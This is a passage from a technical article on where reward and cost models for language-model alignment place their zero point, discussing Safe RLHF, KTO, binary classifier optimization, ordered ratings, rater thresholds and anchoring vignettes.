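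They then trained a language model to maximize reward while keeping its average cost at or below a limit. The algorithm raises the weight on cost when the average exceeds the limit and lowers it otherwise. If the weight were fixed, as in ordinary penalized training, adding a constant to every cost would have no effect. Here the zero point matters because shifting it can change whether the average exceeds the limit, and therefore how the algorithm adjusts the weight.

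The limit on the average cost was 0 in the first round and −3 in the others. A response with a cost of −3 has a 95% chance of a "safe" label. But because the limit applies only to the average, a model could meet the −3 limit with half its responses at −8 and half at +2. Each response at +2 would have an 88% chance of a "harmful" label.

After three rounds, the share of responses that crowdworkers judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human evaluators also found the responses more helpful. A cost model trained on data from all three rounds predicted the safety label correctly for 86% of test responses and the harmlessness ranking for 70% of pairs. When Dai and colleagues used the output of a plain safety classifier as the cost, harmlessness improved much less, which suggests the comparisons added useful information.

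The zero in this model is largely the research team's own standard. About 200 people applied to label the data, and the team hired 70 who matched at least 90% of its answers on a test. The team also checked a sample of each batch and required 90% agreement before accepting it.

### Whether comparisons can overrule labels

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that comparisons can push a safe response past zero. In their example, two responses both have "safe" labels, but raters always rank the second as slightly more harmful. Each comparison pushes the second response's cost up, and each label pushes it down. If the first response's cost stays at −0.9 and there are $n$ comparisons for every label, the second response's cost $C$ settles where

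$$\sigma(C) = n\,\sigma(-0.9-C)$$

With $n=2$, $C$ is about 0.1, so the model classifies a safe response as harmful. Pandit and colleagues get $n=2$, the ratio of comparisons to labels, from five responses, which have five labels and allow ten pairwise comparisons.

However, Dai and colleagues' published loss includes both labels with every comparison. The ratio for the second response is then 1, and its cost settles at −0.45, on the correct side of zero. The objection does apply to a developer who counts each label only once.

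Pandit and colleagues also have experimental evidence, which is harder to dismiss. They trained a cost model on labels alone, using 2,500 examples, and compared it with the Safe RLHF cost model on 1,000 responses. Human experts checked the responses that each model called safe:

| Cost model | Called safe | Experts agreed | Experts disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 94 | 86 | 8 |
| Labels only | 786 | 714 | 72 |

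When either model labeled a response safe, it was right about 91% of the time, but the Safe RLHF model labeled most of the safe responses unsafe. The test favored the labels-only model, since that model's training data came from the same project as the test data. But the Safe RLHF model also did far worse on XSTest, an outside benchmark of harmful prompts and harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

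Pandit and colleagues blame sensitivity to keywords. For example, the Safe RLHF model gave a cost of 0.80 to a response that advised calling a locksmith. A misplaced zero could produce similar totals, and a developer could check for one by raising the threshold. If a higher threshold let through many more safe responses but few more harmful ones, the ranking would be sound and only the zero would be wrong. If it let through both kinds equally, the ranking would be wrong.

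Later researchers have extended and reused Safe RLHF. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies it to models that process images as well as text. *BSO* (2026) uses the safety labels directly by subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward of any response labeled unsafe. As the penalty grows, the best policy stops giving unsafe responses, however helpful they are. Using the labels directly removes the need to estimate a threshold, but the labels still reflect the raters' standard.

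### Reference points from single labels

Kahneman–Tversky optimization trains a language model directly on labels of "desirable" and "undesirable", without a separate reward model. Its name comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, score a response by the same log ratio as direct preference optimization, $r = \log(\pi/\pi_0)$, and use these losses:

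$$\text{desirable: } \lambda_D\big[1-\sigma(\beta(r-z_0))\big] \qquad \text{undesirable: } \lambda_U\big[1-\sigma(\beta(z_0-r))\big]$$

Here $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ are weights and $z_0$ is the reference point. In theory, $z_0$ is the average of $r$ over everything the current model might write. Computing this would be slow, so Ethayarajh and colleagues pair each prompt in a batch with a response to a different prompt, average the log ratios, and replace a negative average with zero. They use the result as $z_0$ for every example in the batch.

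This reference point can't be an acceptability threshold, because the current model's responses score $z_0$ on average by definition, whether raters would accept all of them or none. Ethayarajh and colleagues say that $z_0$ only controls where the loss flattens out, and that developers can sometimes set it to zero. It still helps training, since one model's score on a test of school mathematics fell from 53.5% to 49.5% without it.

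They also prove that the separate constant for each prompt affects values relative to a fixed reference point, even though it affects neither comparisons nor the best policy.

The weights can change which responses the model learns to favor. If a share $p$ of raters call a response desirable, these losses push its score up whenever $\lambda_D\,p$ exceeds $\lambda_U(1-p)$. With equal weights, this requires a majority of raters. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend weighting desirable examples 10 to 15 times as heavily if there are ten undesirable examples for each desirable one. With a weight of 10, the losses push up the score of any response that more than about 9% of raters call desirable. This weighting is reasonable if the developer discarded most of the good examples, but if raters disliked most responses, it lowers the standard, much as resampling rejections does.

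Binary classifier optimization, from Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, trains a classifier to separate thumbs-up from thumbs-down responses. The classifier's log-odds are the score used in direct preference optimization minus a shift $\delta$. Jung and colleagues prove that, on paired data, the classifier's loss is always larger than the loss of direct preference optimization, so reducing the first also limits the second. To bring the two closer together, they set $\delta$ halfway between the average scores of the two groups:

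$$\delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\text{average thumbs-up score} + \text{average thumbs-down score}\big)$$

If the thumbs-up average is 1 and the thumbs-down average is −1, $\delta$ is 0. If the developer adds many excellent responses and the thumbs-up average rises to 3, $\delta$ becomes 1. A response with a score of 0.5 then falls below the reference point, even though the raters have not become stricter.

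Jung and colleagues also correct for differences between the prompts in the two groups. Suppose users approve 80 of 100 writing responses and 20 of 100 coding responses. The correction multiplies the weight of each thumbs-down example by 4 for writing and by 0.25 for coding, so that each topic has the same total weight among thumbs-down examples as among thumbs-up examples. This stops the model from learning that writing is good and coding is bad, but it also removes the evidence that the responses to coding prompts are worse, as resampling by topic does.

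### Turning comparisons into labels

Both methods can use existing comparison data if the developer treats the chosen response as desirable and the rejected one as undesirable. Ethayarajh and colleagues call this a naive assumption, made for simplicity, and expect a better conversion to improve results. Rho and Lee object that being chosen shows only that a response was better than the alternative.

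The problem is easy to see with two pairs of responses, one good and one bad:

| Response | Utility minus threshold | Raters who would accept it | Labeled "desirable" after conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good pair, better | 3 | 95% | 73% |
| Good pair, worse | 2 | 88% | 27% |
| Bad pair, better | −2 | 12% | 73% |
| Bad pair, worse | −3 | 5% | 27% |

The converted labels are the same for both pairs, because the conversion puts the zero halfway between the two responses whatever their quality. An ordinary classifier trained on these labels would also double the gap from 1 to 2, because it would score the two responses in each pair +1 and −1.

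Ethayarajh and colleagues also trained on only one response per prompt and still got better results than direct preference optimization. This shows that their method doesn't need pairs, but it doesn't show that the labels mean "acceptable". A label taken from a comparison still means only "better" or "worse" than the other response, even after that response is removed.

Ratings are a better source of labels, although someone has to choose the cutoff. Jung and colleagues counted a helpfulness score of 5 as thumbs-up and anything lower as thumbs-down, so a response that scored 4 was labeled undesirable.

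### Graded ratings

Ratings with more than two grades need more than one threshold. In the ordered logit model, the chance that a rater gives grade $k$ or lower is

$$P(\text{grade} \le k) = \sigma(\zeta_k - u)$$

where $\zeta_k$ is the boundary between grade $k$ and the next one up. With grades of bad, normal and good and boundaries at −1 and 1, a response with a utility of 0 has a 27% chance of "bad", 46% of "normal" and 27% of "good". A constant added to the utility and to both boundaries cancels, so the developer still has to decide which boundary should be the zero.

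Graded comparisons, such as "slightly better" and "significantly better", don't fix the zero point. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies the ordered logit model to them and learns the boundaries between grades from data. But these boundaries apply to the difference between two rewards, so a constant added to both still cancels.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a reward model that gives a probability for each rating from 1 to 9. Its basic version learns from comparisons, by raising the probability that the chosen response is rated higher than the rejected one. Ratings of 2 and 1 fit a comparison as well as ratings of 9 and 8. A second version therefore adds labels of bad, normal and good, and learns to rate bad responses 1 to 3, normal ones 4 to 6 and good ones 7 to 9.

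The researchers tested both versions on 100 responses that experts had picked as good and 100 they had picked as bad. The basic version tended to rate the good ones above 5 and the bad ones below. This may be because the model gives its ratings as ordinary digits, and its training text includes many people's ratings on such scales. Adding the labels moved the ratings further apart, mostly into the intended ranges. It also cut the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy from 10.6% to 5.2%.

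Telling clearly good responses from clearly bad ones is an easy test, because a zero that is off by a full point would still separate them. On standard benchmarks, the labels raised some scores and lowered others. The researchers suspect errors in the general-purpose labels, which an AI system wrote and people only lightly corrected.

### Checking the noise

Training on comparisons and labels together, as Safe RLHF does, assumes that both are equally noisy. A developer can test this assumption by comparing the distances between utilities that each kind of data implies.

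Suppose the utilities of two responses, estimated from comparisons, are 2.0 apart. If raters accept the first response 73% of the time and the second 27% of the time, the utilities estimated from the labels are $\ln(73/27) = 1.0$ and −1.0, which are also 2.0 apart. If the acceptance rates are 62% and 38%, the utilities are 0.49 and −0.49, only about half as far apart.

One explanation is that individual raters are less consistent when they give labels. Another is that raters are each consistent but have different thresholds, so a response well above one person's threshold is below another's. To halve the distance, the thresholds would need a standard deviation of about 3, which is more than the gap between the two responses.

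The developer can distinguish noisy labels from varying thresholds by having each rater label many responses, some of them twice. If raters contradict themselves, the labels are noisy, and the developer needs an extra parameter that rescales them to match the comparisons. If each rater is consistent but different raters draw the line in different places, the thresholds vary, and the developer needs a separate $t_a$ for each rater.

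In this example, both explanations put the zero halfway between the two responses. But if the thresholds are lopsided, the zero can move too. Suppose a tenth of raters reject everything and the rest have a threshold of zero. A response at that threshold then gets 45% approval, and a response needs a utility of 0.22 to reach 50%.

### How thresholds differ

Several studies show raters using the same scale differently. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a language model used only three of five labels across fifty judgments, while one human annotator used four and another used all five. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked an AI system's annotations of emissions tables. Those with a more negative attitude to AI made more corrections, including unnecessary ones, while those with a favorable attitude missed more errors.

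Instructions also affect where ratings fall relative to zero. *The Model as One Rater Among Several* (2026) asked language models to place political actors on 21-point scales, first without definitions and then with them. The two sets of ratings correlated at about 0.90, but the definitions moved each rating by 1.79 points on average. One model placed the Israeli party Likud at +4 for liberal democracy, then at −3 once the instructions specified that the scale also covered how a party uses power. Such a change would barely affect the correlation, even though it moves the party across zero.

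The meaning of a safety label also depends on the instructions given to annotators. Pandit and colleagues told annotators to mark any information that could help someone cause harm as unsafe, whatever the user's intent, so their "safe" label may not mean the same thing as Dai and colleagues'.

There is less direct evidence on whether standards differ between prompts, and Rho and Lee only assumed that they do. Standards seem fairly stable within a session, since *Bias in the Loop* found that the accuracy of the AI's first three annotations had no effect on how people judged the next seven. Over months, however, Arena's voters became more likely to reject both answers from the same pair of models.

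### Anchoring vignettes

Survey researchers use anchoring vignettes to correct for differences in respondents' standards. Everyone rates the same examples, so differences in those ratings show how strict each person is.

For a reward model, the vignettes could be five responses to one prompt, with utilities of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 estimated from comparisons. If Ana accepts the best three and Ben accepts only the best one, Ana's threshold is around −0.5 and Ben's around 1.5. Adding 2 to any score based on Ben's labels converts it to Ana's standard. Raters are not perfectly consistent, so the developer would use more examples and estimate each threshold statistically.

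The method rests on two assumptions. The first is that raters apply the same standard to the vignettes as to everything else. This fails if Ben recognizes the vignettes as a test and becomes stricter. The second is that everyone sees the vignettes the same way, apart from noise. This fails if one of the five responses contains a chemistry mistake that only Ben notices, because he would then look strict when he is better informed. If raters disagree about the order of the vignettes, the second assumption is probably wrong, but agreement doesn't prove it right.

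*Rating the Raters* (2026) uses a similar idea to compare language models with people as judges of hate speech. It first uses human ratings to estimate how hateful each comment is and how difficult each survey question is. It then holds these values fixed while fitting the rest of the statistical model to the language models' answers. This puts the language models on the same scale as the human raters, provided both respond to the same qualities in a comment.

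Vignettes can also reveal drift if raters judge them again every month. If standards depend on the type of prompt, each type needs its own vignettes. Even perfect vignettes only put raters on a common scale, so the developer still has to decide whether the zero should be Ana's standard, Ben's or an average.

### Comparing two anchors

A more general check is to estimate the zero from two kinds of anchor and compare the results. For example, a developer could ask some raters whether a response is acceptable and ask others whether they would rather have that response or none. Suppose 60% of the first group call the response acceptable and 68% of the second group prefer it to no response. The implied scores are 0.41 and 0.75, so the two zeros are 0.35 apart.

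With different raters for each question, the standard error of this gap depends on the number of answers:

| Raters per question | Gap between the zeros | Standard error | Gap divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 1.2 |
| 1,600 | 0.35 | 0.07 | 4.7 |

With 100 raters, sampling error could easily explain the gap. If the gap is still there with 1,600, the questions are measuring different things. Assigning raters to the questions at random rules out one group being stricter as the explanation.

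The developer should then repeat the test with a response on the other side of zero, to see whether the two questions have different standards or one is just noisier. Suppose 40% of raters call this response acceptable. If the second question has a lower standard, which adds 0.35 to every score, 49% should prefer the response to no response. If it has the same standard but less noise, which stretches scores away from zero, only 32% should. The gap may also vary by topic, in which case a single correction won't work.

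When two questions set different standards, the average of their zeros matches neither standard. Health researchers faced this problem when immediate death and a life of zero length gave different zeros. The developer should keep the question that matches the decision, just as the wording of "none of these" in a choice survey should also fit it.

Published evaluations sometimes use two standards without comparing them in this way. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) counts a response as safe in one test if its Safe RLHF cost is zero or less, and in another if GPT-4 scores it above 5. Either cutoff could be the stricter one, so a model might look safe by one and unsafe by the other. The first test is also less independent than it seems, because the same cost model guided training.
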